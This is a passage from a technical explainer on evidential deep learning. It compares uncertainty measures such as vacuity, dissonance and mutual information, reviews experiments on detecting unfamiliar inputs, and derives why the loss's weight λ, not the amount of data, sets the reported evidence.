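| Coin B, Dir(1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Coin A, Dir(501, 501) | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0005 | −2.73 |
| Coin C, Dir(1001, 1) | 0.002 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.0004 | −5.91 |
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| Dir(20, 20, 50) | 0.033 | 0.592 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.011 | −3.49 |

Vacuity separates coin B, which was never tossed, from the other two, and dissonance separates the fair coin A from coin C, which always lands heads. The entropy of the mean is the same for A and B, so it can't distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge. Differential entropy is higher for B than for A, but it also differs widely between A and C, which were tossed the same number of times. Its value for a flat Dirichlet also changes with the number of classes, so it is useful only for comparing outputs of the same network.

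Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* that mutual information can't separate the two cases either, because it is low for both. That seems too strong. A value of 0.193 is low compared with the maximum of 0.693, but it is nearly 400 times the value for coin A, so a detector that only ranks inputs could easily separate the two. When all the parameters are large, mutual information is close to (K − 1)/(2S), so it falls as concentration rises, much as vacuity does.

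### A confident prediction needs a lot of evidence

In the coin example, the mean and the concentration look independent because coins A and B both have a mean of one half. If a Dirichlet's parameters must be at least 1, an even split is the only mean it can have at every permitted concentration. Other means require more evidence.

In the 2018 method, α_k = e_k + 1, so every parameter is at least 1. The K − 1 classes other than the top one therefore take up at least K − 1 of the total S, and the top class's probability is at most

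1 − (K − 1)/S

*Decoupling Is Not Identification* (Wang, 2026), a study of language models, states this bound. It means that the network can't combine a confident prediction with little evidence. With ten classes, a 99% prediction needs S to be at least 900, which means at least 890 units of evidence and a vacuity of no more than 0.011. With 1,000 classes, S has to be at least 99,900. A ten-class network with a vacuity of 0.5 can't give any class more than 55%.

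Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax classifier was 91% confident about random noise. An evidential network with the same confidence would need a concentration of at least 100, so its vacuity could be no higher than 0.1. Overconfidence in the mean therefore forces vacuity down as well, and vacuity can't serve as an independent warning for unfamiliar inputs, where a user would most want one.

The bound can be defended as Bayesian reasoning, since counting labels from a flat prior over ten classes also takes 890 examples of one class in a row to reach 99%. But a flat prior treats ambiguous inputs as common, and in most image collections they are rare. Someone who knows that nearly all digits have one clear reading could reasonably be confident after a handful of similar examples.

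Lowering Chen and colleagues' adjustable prior weight W reduces the concentration S that a confident prediction requires, but doesn't change how low its vacuity must be. With ten classes, a 99% prediction requires a concentration of 900 when W = 10 and only 90 when W = 1. Vacuity, u = W/S, is 0.011 in both cases. For any W, the top probability is at most 1 − u(K − 1)/K, so a high vacuity always rules out a confident prediction.

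A network can avoid the bound by computing the mean m with a softmax and the concentration S with a separate output, then setting α_k = S × m_k. Wang points out that this gives the network more freedom without settling what S should mean. The change also removes a side effect that can be useful. In the original design, the concentration can be low only when the network spreads its prediction over many classes, so vacuity carries some of the information in an ordinary confidence score.

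### When does the mean show ambiguity?

The mean is a good measure of ambiguity for coin A because it is based on a thousand tosses. Coin B has the same mean, but it comes only from the prior, so it isn't evidence about the coin.

Of the two candidate measures of ambiguity, expected entropy is high for coin B, at 0.5 nats or 72% of the maximum, while dissonance is zero. The expected entropy is an average over all the biases the coin might have, and zero dissonance means only that nobody has seen conflicting results, so it would be a mistake to take either figure as an estimate of how random the coin is.

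Dissonance at least makes the limitation visible, because it can't exceed the sum of the beliefs, which is 1 − u. Vacuity and dissonance therefore never add up to more than 1, as Zhao and colleagues' theorem states. An input with a vacuity of 0.8 can have a dissonance of at most 0.2, however ambiguous it is. Because high vacuity leaves the ambiguity unknown, it makes sense to check vacuity first and interpret dissonance only if vacuity is low.

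Even with plenty of evidence, dissonance doesn't show how many classes the evidence is split among, whereas entropy does. With ten classes and a total concentration of 1,000, dissonance is 0.99 whether the 990 units of evidence are split evenly between a 4 and a 9 or among all ten digits. The entropy of the mean is 0.75 nats in the first case and 2.30 in the second, so it is a better guide to how hard the label is to guess.

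There is also some disagreement about whether dissonance measures ambiguity. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include Kaplan and Jøsang, treats it as a form of epistemic uncertainty. That can't be right for coin A, since further tosses would not remove the conflict. It is more plausible when there is little evidence. If a coin has landed heads twice and tails twice, the dissonance is 0.67, but the next hundred tosses could show that it nearly always lands heads. So dissonance measures conflict in the evidence so far, and that conflict reflects ambiguity only once there is enough evidence.

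### Adding ambiguity to missing knowledge

The entropy measures treat total uncertainty as the sum of expected entropy, which is meant to show ambiguity, and mutual information, which is meant to show missing knowledge. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, still describes this as standard practice. The most detailed criticism is in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), which lists properties that such measures should have and shows that the entropy measures lack several of them. The paper measures entropy in bits, so an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit.

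One objection is that mutual information understates complete ignorance. A flat distribution over a coin's bias is the usual way to represent knowing nothing, so missing knowledge should be at its maximum. Mutual information is only 0.28 bits in this case, and the other 0.72 bits count as ambiguity. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a coin that has either two heads or two tails with equal probability. Someone who knows this about the coin already knows a good deal, because a single toss will reveal the rest. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

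This objection is weaker for Sensoy and colleagues' networks than for second-order distributions in general. A Dirichlet approaches the case of a coin with either two heads or two tails only when its parameters approach zero, and these networks output parameters of at least 1. For two classes, the flat Dirichlet has the highest mutual information of any output they can produce, so mutual information correctly ranks it as showing the most missing knowledge, even though the value looks small.

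Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when a distribution moves without becoming wider. Suppose one coin's probability of heads is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and another's anywhere between 0.45 and 0.85. The two ranges are equally wide, yet the second coin has slightly higher mutual information. The formula gives 0.039 bits for the first coin and 0.043 for the second, although Wimmer and colleagues print 0.04 and 0.08.

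A third objection, from Wimmer and colleagues, was mistaken. They said that mutual information can fail to rise when a distribution spreads out around the same mean. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, proved in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* that it never falls in that situation. The original counterexample compared distributions with means of 0.7 and 0.5, so it did not keep the mean fixed.

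The most general objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of ambiguity and missing knowledge. Before a model has seen any data, total uncertainty and missing knowledge should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, the sum then forces ambiguity to be zero, even for an input with two equally likely labels. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the total minus the missing knowledge can at best be a lower bound on the true ambiguity. In one experiment, they trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10, from 1% to all of it. The measured ambiguity started high and fell as the training set grew, although the photographs were equally clear throughout.

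Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, defend adding the two parts but change what they mean. The new meanings can be explained using a forecaster whose penalty depends on the probability given to the actual outcome. Total uncertainty is the lowest penalty the forecaster can expect now, ambiguity is the penalty to expect after learning the true probabilities, and missing knowledge is the difference. With the logarithmic penalty, a forecaster facing coin B expects a penalty of 1 bit now and 0.72 bits after learning the coin's bias, so learning the bias reduces the expected penalty on the next toss by 0.28 bits. In the two-heads-or-two-tails case, learning which kind of coin it is would reduce the expected penalty by the full bit.

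Under this reading, the sum is correct by definition. The low value for a flat distribution also makes sense, because it measures how much knowing the bias would improve the next forecast, and many of the possible biases would leave that forecast poor anyway. The defence doesn't justify using 0.72 as an estimate of coin B's own ambiguity, though people often read the expected entropy that way.

### Alternatives to mutual information

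Other penalties lead to other measures. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, recover many of the existing definitions from a single decomposition of expected loss, so much of the disagreement comes down to which loss one cares about. Squared error gives measures based on variance, which Sale and colleagues favour because they don't change when a distribution moves without becoming wider. For a Dirichlet, the total is 1 − Σ_k m_k², and the part for missing knowledge is

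(1 − Σ_k m_k²) / (S + 1)

This is the same expression as the variance part of Sensoy and colleagues' training loss. It still depends on the mean, because a Dirichlet with a fixed concentration becomes narrower as its mean moves towards a corner. Coins A and C were each tossed 1,000 times, but the measure is about 0.0005 for A and 0.000002 for C, some 250 times lower. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) makes a related criticism, that variance hides missing knowledge about rare classes because their probabilities are close to zero.

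*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) replaces mutual information with the expected pairwise KL divergence, which is the average divergence of one probability vector from another when both are drawn independently from the second-order distribution. For a Dirichlet, the digamma terms cancel and the result is exactly (K − 1)/S, or vacuity multiplied by (K − 1)/K. Vacuity therefore has a meaning outside subjective logic, as a measure of how much two plausible answers would differ. Vacuity and the expected pairwise divergence are the only measures of missing knowledge described here that don't depend on the Dirichlet's mean.

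### Which measure do researchers use?

Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential methods and found no consensus on which measures to use. They list Sensoy and colleagues among those who measure missing knowledge by the concentration, and Malinin and Gales among those who use mutual information. Only one of the methods they reviewed used differential entropy. More recently, *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), which replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution, adopted the variance measures. A paper can also define one measure and test another. Sensoy and colleagues assessed their method's uncertainty only by the entropy of the mean, according to *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, and this measure gives coins A and B the same value.

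For ensembles, the choice of measure may not matter much. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks and compared how well mutual information and the variance measure detected unfamiliar images. The AUROC values differed by at most 0.013 across four pairs of datasets.

However, the choice of measure can reverse the order of two evidential outputs. Suppose a network gives Dir(50, 1) for a clear image and Dir(101, 101) for an ambiguous one. The clear image has about a quarter as much evidence behind it, so it should get the higher score for missing knowledge. It does under vacuity, which gives 0.039 for the clear image and 0.010 for the ambiguous one, and under mutual information, which gives 0.0083 and 0.0025. But the variance measure gives 0.0007 and 0.0025, and the entropy of the mean gives 0.10 and 0.69, so both rank the ambiguous image higher. A detector using variance or the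 entropy of the mean would therefore flag the ambiguous image as the less familiar one, even if the network had set its mean and concentration perfectly.

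## What did the first experiments test?

Sensoy and colleagues tested whether their networks became less confident when given unfamiliar images or images altered to cause mistakes. The networks did, and more so than the rival methods. But the experiments could not show whether a network can tell an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one, because none included images known to be ambiguous and the comparisons with other methods used only the entropy of the mean prediction. Later experiments used vacuity and dissonance side by side, although the best results came from networks with extra training on what counts as unfamiliar.

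### The 2018 experiments

The experiments mainly used LeNet, a small image classifier, and compared the evidential version with an ordinary softmax network, dropout, an ensemble and several approximate Bayesian networks. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the evidential network classified 99.3% of the test images correctly, and the others scored between 99.1% and 99.5%. Sensoy and colleagues also trained a larger LeNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). The evidential version classified 83% of new images from those classes correctly, compared with 76% for softmax, 79% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout. The evidential figures may be slightly too low because Sensoy and colleagues counted every output with zero evidence as a mistake.

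The unfamiliar inputs for the digit classifier were letters from the notMNIST collection. For the photograph classifier, they were the five classes it had never seen: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer. No prediction could be right, so the ideal entropy was the maximum. In both experiments, the evidential network came closer to the maximum than any other method tested.

The altered images were adversarial examples, which contain small changes calculated to make a network fail. As the changes grew, every network became less accurate. The dropout network kept the highest accuracy on the digits but still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, while the evidential network's entropy rose on its wrong answers.

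Sensoy and colleagues used vacuity in two further demonstrations. In one, they gradually rotated a handwritten 1. The softmax network classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability each time. The evidential network's vacuity rose from about 50 degrees onwards. In the other, they rejected test images whose vacuity was above a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, accuracy on the remaining images rose to 100%.

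### What high entropy leaves open

Sensoy and colleagues compared methods by entropy because the other methods output class probabilities and had no vacuity, the measure of missing evidence, to compare. This was a fair comparison, but a network that found strong and equal evidence for all ten digits in an image of a letter would have scored as well as one that found no evidence for any digit.

The entropy plots also covered only the unfamiliar images. A network that gave almost even probabilities to every image would have done very well on them, and it could still have been accurate, since the right class needs only a slightly higher probability than the others. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) reports a similar case in a comparison of eight methods trained on CIFAR-10. The original evidential method gave unfamiliar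 images the most nearly even probabilities of the eight, so the 2018 plots would have ranked it first. But it had the lowest AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, at 0.76 for CIFAR-100 and 0.75 for photographs of house numbers.

The rejection experiment did use vacuity, but on ordinary test images, where some mistakes presumably come from ambiguous digits. If vacuity measured only missing knowledge, an ambiguous digit with plenty of conflicting evidence would have low vacuity and would not be rejected. Accuracy on the remaining images reached 100%, which suggests that vacuity was raised for hard images of every kind. The training penalty encourages this because it is meant to remove evidence from whatever the network can't classify. This helps avoid mistakes, but it counts slightly against the claim that vacuity measures only missing knowledge.

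The 2018 experiments also did not vary the amount of training data, although uncertainty from missing knowledge should shrink as data grows. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested this on artificial two-class data with known class probabilities. They trained six kinds of model on between 250 and 10,000 points and measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the estimated class probability. On ordinary test points, the evidential network's average uncertainty rose with more data, while it fell or stayed level for the other five. Very far from the training data, the evidential network's uncertainty was close to zero, when it should have been high. Its class probabilities were reasonably accurate wherever there was enough data. The network therefore failed a direct test of the property that vacuity is supposed to have, though Grefsrud and colleagues warn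 against generalising from a few artificial datasets.

### Vacuity for unfamiliar inputs, dissonance for mistakes

Zhao and colleagues tested dissonance and vacuity on graphs, in which the items to classify are linked, like papers that cite one another. They used each measure to find items that the network had misclassified and, separately, items from categories left out of training. They expected dissonance to be better at the first task and vacuity at the second.

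Their plain model applies the 2018 method to graphs. Their full model has several additions, including a training target that assigns less evidence to items further from labelled ones. The table shows AUROC in percent, with the entropy of an ordinary softmax network for comparison.

| Task and dataset | Plain: vacuity | Plain: dissonance | Full: vacuity | Full: dissonance | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
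| Mistakes, Cora | 70.2 | 81.5 | 70.6 | 82.4 | 79.6 |
| Mistakes, Citeseer | 64.9 | 73.6 | 65.4 | 74.0 | 71.4 |
| Mistakes, Pubmed | 62.6 | 69.0 | 64.1 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| Left-out categories, Cora | 84.5 | 81.0 | 87.6 | 75.5 | 80.7 |
| Left-out categories, Citeseer | 78.4 | 59.4 | 84.8 | 55.2 | 70.8 |
| Left-out categories, Pubmed | 71.5 | 68.2 | 74.6 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Left-out categories, Amazon Photo | 63.4 | 78.1 | 93.4 | 76.4 | 84.4 |
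| Left-out categories, Amazon Computer | 53.2 | 70.1 | 82.3 | 76.6 | 74.0 |
| Left-out categories, Coauthor Physics | 88.2 | 85.8 | 91.3 | 87.6 | 89.1 |

The full model follows the expected pattern throughout, but the plain model doesn't. On the two Amazon datasets, the plain model's vacuity was worse at finding left-out categories than either its dissonance or softmax entropy. When Zhao and colleagues added the distance-based target on Amazon Photo, vacuity's score rose from 64.0 to 93.4. So vacuity worked there because they had trained the network on which items were far from the labelled ones, which it had not learned from the 2018 loss.

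Even where the pattern holds, the measures overlap. In the plain model on Cora, dissonance scored 81.5 for mistakes and 81.0 for left-out categories, so a high value did little to distinguish the two problems. One reason may be that an unfamiliar item often resembles several familiar ones. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier with no class for statues. Shown the Statue of Liberty with a parachutist nearby, it assigned 0.47 of its belief to "parachute" and 0.33 to "church", which gave a dissonance of 0.65 and a vacuity of only 0.21.

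*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* tests the same pairing on images. Its network trains alongside a generator of artificial unfamiliar images, and the loss rewards high vacuity on them. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, vacuity reached an AUROC of 99.5%, and the entropy of the same network's mean prediction reached 98.6%. The original evidential method, scored by entropy, reached 75.0%, so the choice of measure mattered much less than the extra training. An ordinary softmax network reached 86.3%, and softmax beat the original method on 10 of the paper's 11 dataset pairs. Before the extra training, the evidential network gave arbitrary inputs a vacuity of only about 0.2.

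Results for text are similar. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, Hu and Khan (2021) adapted BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify news articles, questions or film reviews. They tested each classifier on five other collections of text. The original evidential method, again scored by entropy, averaged about 69% AUROC for each classifier. After training on outside text and artificially distorted examples, the classifiers averaged 99.7% for news, 99.4% for questions and 91.9% for reviews when scored by vacuity.

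Hu and Khan also tested how much of the improvement came from the outside text alone, which was a set of Wikipedia sentences. Trained with those sentences, the evidential network averaged 99.1%, 99.5% and 87.8%. An ordinary softmax network trained to be uncertain about the same sentences averaged 98.6%, 95.3% and 86.7%. The evidential output therefore added 0.5 to 4.2 points. Most of the improvement came from training on examples of unfamiliar text, which any classifier can do.

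The image and text experiments also compared correctly classified and misclassified examples from the familiar data. Mistakes tended to have high dissonance and low vacuity, while unfamiliar inputs had high vacuity. Part of this contrast follows from the formula, since high vacuity leaves little room for dissonance. But the formula doesn't force mistakes to have low vacuity, so that result is more informative. *EVINET* (2025) still uses this distinction in work on graphs, with one module that detects misclassified items by dissonance and another that detects unfamiliar ones by vacuity.

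### Is a misclassified input an ambiguous one?

These experiments use mistakes as a proxy for ambiguity, but the two don't always occur together. If an image is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, a perfect classifier still gets the label right half the time, so ambiguous images also end up among the correct predictions. Some mistakes come from missing knowledge instead, as when a network misclassifies a clear image, such as the barred 7, because it has seen too few like it.

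Suppose that 10 of every 100 inputs are even splits between two classes, and the network gets 5 of them right. The other 90 are clear, but the network gets 5 of them wrong because it had too few training examples. A score that detected ambiguity perfectly would flag only the 10 even splits. Its AUROC for finding mistakes would be just 0.72, because it would miss the 5 mistakes on clear inputs. A score that flagged those 5 as well would reach 0.97. A measure that mixes ambiguity with missing knowledge therefore does better on this test, but it should do worse if the aim is to separate the two.

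How much this matters depends on why a network makes mistakes. Zhao and colleagues' plain model misclassified about 30% of items on Citeseer, and it seems unlikely that all of them had unclear labels. Mistakes are probably a better guide to ambiguity on MNIST, where the training set is large and the error rate is below 1%.

A small experiment in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* avoids the problem by using three artificial classes that overlap heavily, so points in the overlap are ambiguous whether or not the network classifies them correctly. Dissonance was high and vacuity low in the overlap, while vacuity was high away from all the data. Entropy was high in both places. The method is meant to produce this pattern, but the network was again trained with generated outliers, so the experiment doesn't show that the 2018 loss alone produces it.

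### How does the original method do in later reruns?

Different groups have reported very different accuracies for the original method. Carlotti and colleagues ran it four times each on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its accuracy averaged 91.7% on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points between runs, and 75.4% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. Dropout reached 99.4% on MNIST and 95.3% on CIFAR-10, and varied by about a tenth of a point or less.

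The method did even worse at telling galaxies from quasars by their light spectra, with an average accuracy of 49.6% and a standard deviation of 27.1 points. About 77% of the objects were quasars, so a network that labeled every object a quasar would score 77%, and one that labeled every object a galaxy would score 23%. Two runs of each kind would give almost exactly the reported average and spread, so the networks may have learned nothing.

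Other groups got higher accuracy. Tang and colleagues' rerun reached about 82% on CIFAR-10, and Chen and colleagues' reached 88.5%. Jeong and colleagues, who include Kaplan from the 2018 paper, report accuracies between 95% and 99% on five datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained for 200 epochs and used a deeper network than LeNet on every dataset except MNIST.

Differences in training probably explain much of this. Carlotti and colleagues describe the 2018 method as using the expected cross-entropy and a penalty on all evidence, including evidence for the true class. But Sensoy and colleagues had rejected the expected cross-entropy as less stable and had exempted the true class from the penalty. If the 2026 experiments used the loss as described, they tested a variant of the original method. Chen and colleagues' experiments with the penalty's gradual start showed that small changes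 can matter this much. The low figures show that someone who trains the method without careful tuning may get a poor classifier, not that the method must be inaccurate.

### Training examples that teach the network nothing

One source of these failures is the output layer. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, proved that a training example has no effect on a network's weights if the network gives it zero evidence for every class. Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, and one factor in that slope is the slope of the function that turns scores into evidence. With ReLU, this second slope is zero for negative scores. With softplus or the exponential, evidence never reaches zero, but the slope shrinks as the evidence does.

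The effect is large when there are many classes. If a 100-class network uses the exponential and outputs 0.01 units of evidence for each class, the slope of the expected squared error with respect to the true class's score is about 0.0002. The slope is 0.99 for an ordinary softmax network that gives every class the same probability. The evidential network therefore learns very little from examples for which it has almost no evidence, although those are the examples it most needs to learn from.

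Pandey and Yu also show that the KL penalty doesn't help. It removes evidence from the wrong classes and adds none to the right one, so it tends to move examples closer to zero evidence. On CIFAR-100, a ReLU network with the 2018 squared-error loss reached only 36% accuracy, almost 40 points below softmax. The number of classes alone can't explain that gap, since the softmax model had the same 100 classes.

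An example with no evidence can start to affect training again, because all examples share the same weights and learning from other images can raise its scores. A follow-up paper, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025), describes the problem as a "learning freeze" in which the slopes become extremely small. Both papers recommend the exponential, which has a larger slope than softplus at the same negative score. The difference is small at moderate scores (at −2, the slope is 0.135 for the exponential and 0.119 for softplus), which may be why Chen and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the two on CIFAR-10.

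If the freeze kept a network from learning from some of its training images, the network may give similar images high vacuity even though the training set contained many of them. The network lacks knowledge about such images, but collecting more of them may not help, because with the same loss it would learn little from the new ones too.

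## How much evidence does training lead the network to report?

A network learns to output only as much evidence as its loss rewards, even when every training example affects the weights. For one widely used loss, a short calculation gives the exact amount that a perfectly trained network would output. This amount depends on λ, the weight of the penalty on evidence, and not on the amount of training data. On inputs like those in the training set, vacuity therefore reflects the engineer's choice of λ, and experiments with real images support this. The calculation doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, so evidential networks may still be able to detect them.

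### The target Dirichlet

The loss is the expected cross-entropy plus λ times the KL divergence between the network's output and the flat Dirichlet. The 2018 loss instead uses the expected squared error and exempts the true class from the penalty.

Write q for the Dirichlet that the network outputs for an input, and η_1, …, η_K for the input's true class probabilities. If the label is class c, the loss is

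E_q[−log p_c] + λ × KL(q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where E_q is an average over class probabilities p drawn from q. Class c occurs with probability η_c, so the average loss over many inputs of this kind is

E_q[−Σ_k η_k log p_k] + λ × KL(q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The KL divergence is the average of log q(p) minus the log density of the flat Dirichlet, which is a constant. Taking λ outside the brackets gives

λ × E_q[log q(p) − Σ_k (η_k/λ) log p_k] + constant

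The sum is the logarithm of the product p_1^(η_1/λ) × … × p_K^(η_K/λ). A Dirichlet's density is proportional to just such a product, with exponents α_k − 1, so this one belongs to the Dirichlet with parameters 1 + η_k/λ. The average loss is therefore λ times the KL divergence between q and that Dirichlet, plus a constant. It is lowest when the two are the same, which makes the target Dirichlet

Dir(1 + η_1/λ, …, 1 + η_K/λ)

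The target evidence for class k is η_k/λ. Since the true probabilities add up to one, the total evidence is 1/λ for every input, and the vacuity is

u = K / (K + 1/λ)

Neither formula includes the number of training examples. The table gives the two-class targets for an input whose label is a fair coin flip and for one whose label is certain. Entropies are in nats.

| λ | Input | Target | Vacuity | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
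|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | Dir(1.5, 1.5) | 0.67 | 0.553 | 0.140 |
| 1 | clear | Dir(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.500 | 0.137 |
| 0.1 | even | Dir(6, 6) | 0.17 | 0.653 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | clear | Dir(11, 1) | 0.17 | 0.252 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | even | Dir(51, 51) | 0.02 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | clear | Dir(101, 1) | 0.02 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

For a given λ, the even and the clear input have the same vacuity. (The 2018 loss has a different optimum, because its penalty doesn't apply to evidence for the true class.) Equal vacuity is partly what users of the method want, because ambiguity alone doesn't make an input look unfamiliar. But the vacuity would also be the same if the network had been trained on ten similar images or ten million, and a measure of missing knowledge should differ between those cases.

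The choice of λ also affects the predictions. With ten classes and λ = 1, the target gives a perfectly clear image a probability of only 2/11, or 18%, for its true class. This rises to 92% for λ = 0.01 and 99.9% for λ = 0.0001. Confident predictions with this loss and many classes therefore require a small λ, which also makes vacuity low for all familiar inputs.

### Why more data doesn't help

Carlotti and colleagues derive the same target in another way, which helps to explain why it doesn't depend on the amount of data. They prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in a model where each training image has its own class probabilities and exactly one label. Each image is like a different coin that has been tossed once, with that toss counted 1/λ times. A larger dataset adds more coins without increasing the number of tosses per coin.

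The network uses the same weights for all images, so it can learn that similar images have similar class probabilities. More data should improve its estimate of η, but the loss doesn't reward the network for increasing its evidence as that estimate becomes more reliable. Carlotti and colleagues conclude that training solves only the prediction task, and that the uncertainty is set by the choice of λ rather than learned.

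An engineer could make λ smaller for larger datasets, so that vacuity falls as data accumulates. Vacuity would then follow the right trend on average, but only because of the engineer's choice of λ. Since λ is a single number, reducing it would also lower vacuity by the same amount for every familiar input, including kinds of input absent from the new data.

### Other losses with similar targets

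The target follows from a more general theorem. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) prove that several losses with different justifications are mathematically the same. One is the loss analysed above, which comes from variational inference. Another, used in the posterior network method, replaces the penalty with a reward for high differential entropy, which favours a wide Dirichlet. Because the flat Dirichlet has a constant density, the two losses differ only by a constant. A third, from a later version of Malinin and Gales's prior networks, trains the output to match a Dirichlet with a large fixed amount of evidence for the labelled class, typically 100 or 1,000 units. This amount plays the same role as 1/λ.

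The theorem also covers the expected squared error, provided that the penalty counts all the evidence. The target is then a bell-shaped distribution centred on the true class probabilities, with a width that depends only on λ. The network can only output a Dirichlet, so at best it outputs the one closest to this target. At a given concentration, a Dirichlet is narrower when one class is much more likely than the others, so a clear input needs less concentration to match the target's width. With two classes and λ = 0.01, the closest Dirichlet has a concentration of about 100 for an even input and about 40 for a clear one. Under this loss, a clear familiar input can therefore get a higher vacuity than an even one, but the difference still doesn't depend on the amount of data.

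### What if the network memorises its labels?

The derivation averages over all the labels an input could have. But each training image usually has only one label, and a large enough network can fit all these labels exactly. Carlotti and colleagues prove that a network that does this assigns all 1/λ units of evidence to the training label. Suppose λ = 0.01 and a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 is labelled 4. A network that fits this label exactly outputs 100 units of evidence for 4 and none for 9, when the target is 50 for each.

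Its vacuity is the same as before, because the total is still 100 units. But its dissonance falls from nearly 1 to 0, so the output no longer indicates any ambiguity. On its training images, such a network reports no ambiguity and the same amount of missing knowledge for every image.

Carlotti and colleagues tested the formula for vacuity by training a small network on 100,000 points from two clusters, using six values of λ. The measured vacuity almost exactly matched the prediction each time.

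| λ | Predicted vacuity | Measured vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.286 | 0.287 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

If the network's evidence had matched the roughly 50,000 training points in each cluster, its vacuity would have been about 0.00004 whatever the value of λ. So the experiment confirms that λ controls the amount of evidence, at least in an easy case. It doesn't show whether the network memorised its labels. The clusters didn't overlap, so every label was certain, and memorising the labels would lead to the same output as learning the true probabilities.

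Memorisation might also explain why the evidential network that Grefsrud and colleagues tested became more uncertain as its training set grew. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the class probability. With λ = 0.01, this is about 0.01 for a memorised label, Dir(101, 1), and 0.05 for an even split, Dir(51, 51). A network that can memorise a small dataset but not a large one would therefore become more uncertain by this measure as the dataset grew, with no change in vacuity. This explanation is a guess, and it assumes they used a similar loss.

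### Does reported missing knowledge fall as data grows?

The theorem describes an optimum that a network could reach only with unlimited data and the freedom to set its output for each input separately. Real training stops well short of that, so vacuity might still carry some information about the amount of data. Shen and colleagues tested this by training evidential networks on different amounts of data from CIFAR-10 and measuring the average mutual information on photographs the networks hadn't seen.

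The networks became more accurate as the training set of photographs grew, but their average mutual information, which is meant to measure missing knowledge, stayed almost constant instead of falling. The same happened with artificial two-dimensional data.

Shen and colleagues describe the problem as uncertainty that never vanishes, even with infinite data. In practice, it may matter more that the uncertainty can be too low when data are scarce. With their default λ of 0.0001 and ten classes, the target vacuity, which measures uncertainty from lack of evidence, is 0.001. A network that gets close to this target after training on a few hundred photographs reports almost no such uncertainty when it should report a lot.

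An average over the whole test set could also hide differences between individual photographs. The network might report less evidence for rare kinds of image than for common ones, even if the average barely changes. The experiment doesn't rule this out, although the theorem gives no reason to expect it from a well-trained network.

Other methods can also fail to report less missing knowledge with more data. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), which discusses ensembles and Bayesian networks as well as evidential ones, requires that missing knowledge fall as the training set grows and rise as the model becomes more flexible. In experiments on several standard datasets, measures of missing knowledge often violated both requirements, and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. More data can in principle bring an ensemble's members into agreement, but the theorem shows that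 even perfect training wouldn't fix the problem in an evidential network.

### Does reported ambiguity depend on λ?

The ambiguity of a photograph depends only on the photograph and its possible labels, so a training setting shouldn't change it. Shen and colleagues varied λ and found that the expected entropy, the usual measure of ambiguity, changed with it. Under the formula for the target, the expected entropy of a perfectly clear image in a ten-class task is 1.49 nats with λ = 0.1 and 0.009 nats with λ = 0.0001. The true value is zero, and the highest possible value is 2.30.

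This happens because each class starts with a parameter of 1, which adds apparent ambiguity unless the evidence is large enough to outweigh it. Dividing the evidence for each class by the total corrects this. The target evidence is η_k/λ, so the division gives the true probabilities η_k for any λ, and their entropy would correctly measure ambiguity for a network that had reached the target. No similar correction exists for vacuity, because the target doesn't depend on the amount of data behind a prediction.

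So an evidential network trained with this loss doesn't learn how well the data supports its estimate, which was the reason for outputting a Dirichlet. The theorem counts much less against the method's promise to detect ambiguity, because the network can still learn how ambiguous familiar inputs are, as an ordinary softmax classifier can.

### Why do evidential networks often detect unfamiliar inputs anyway?

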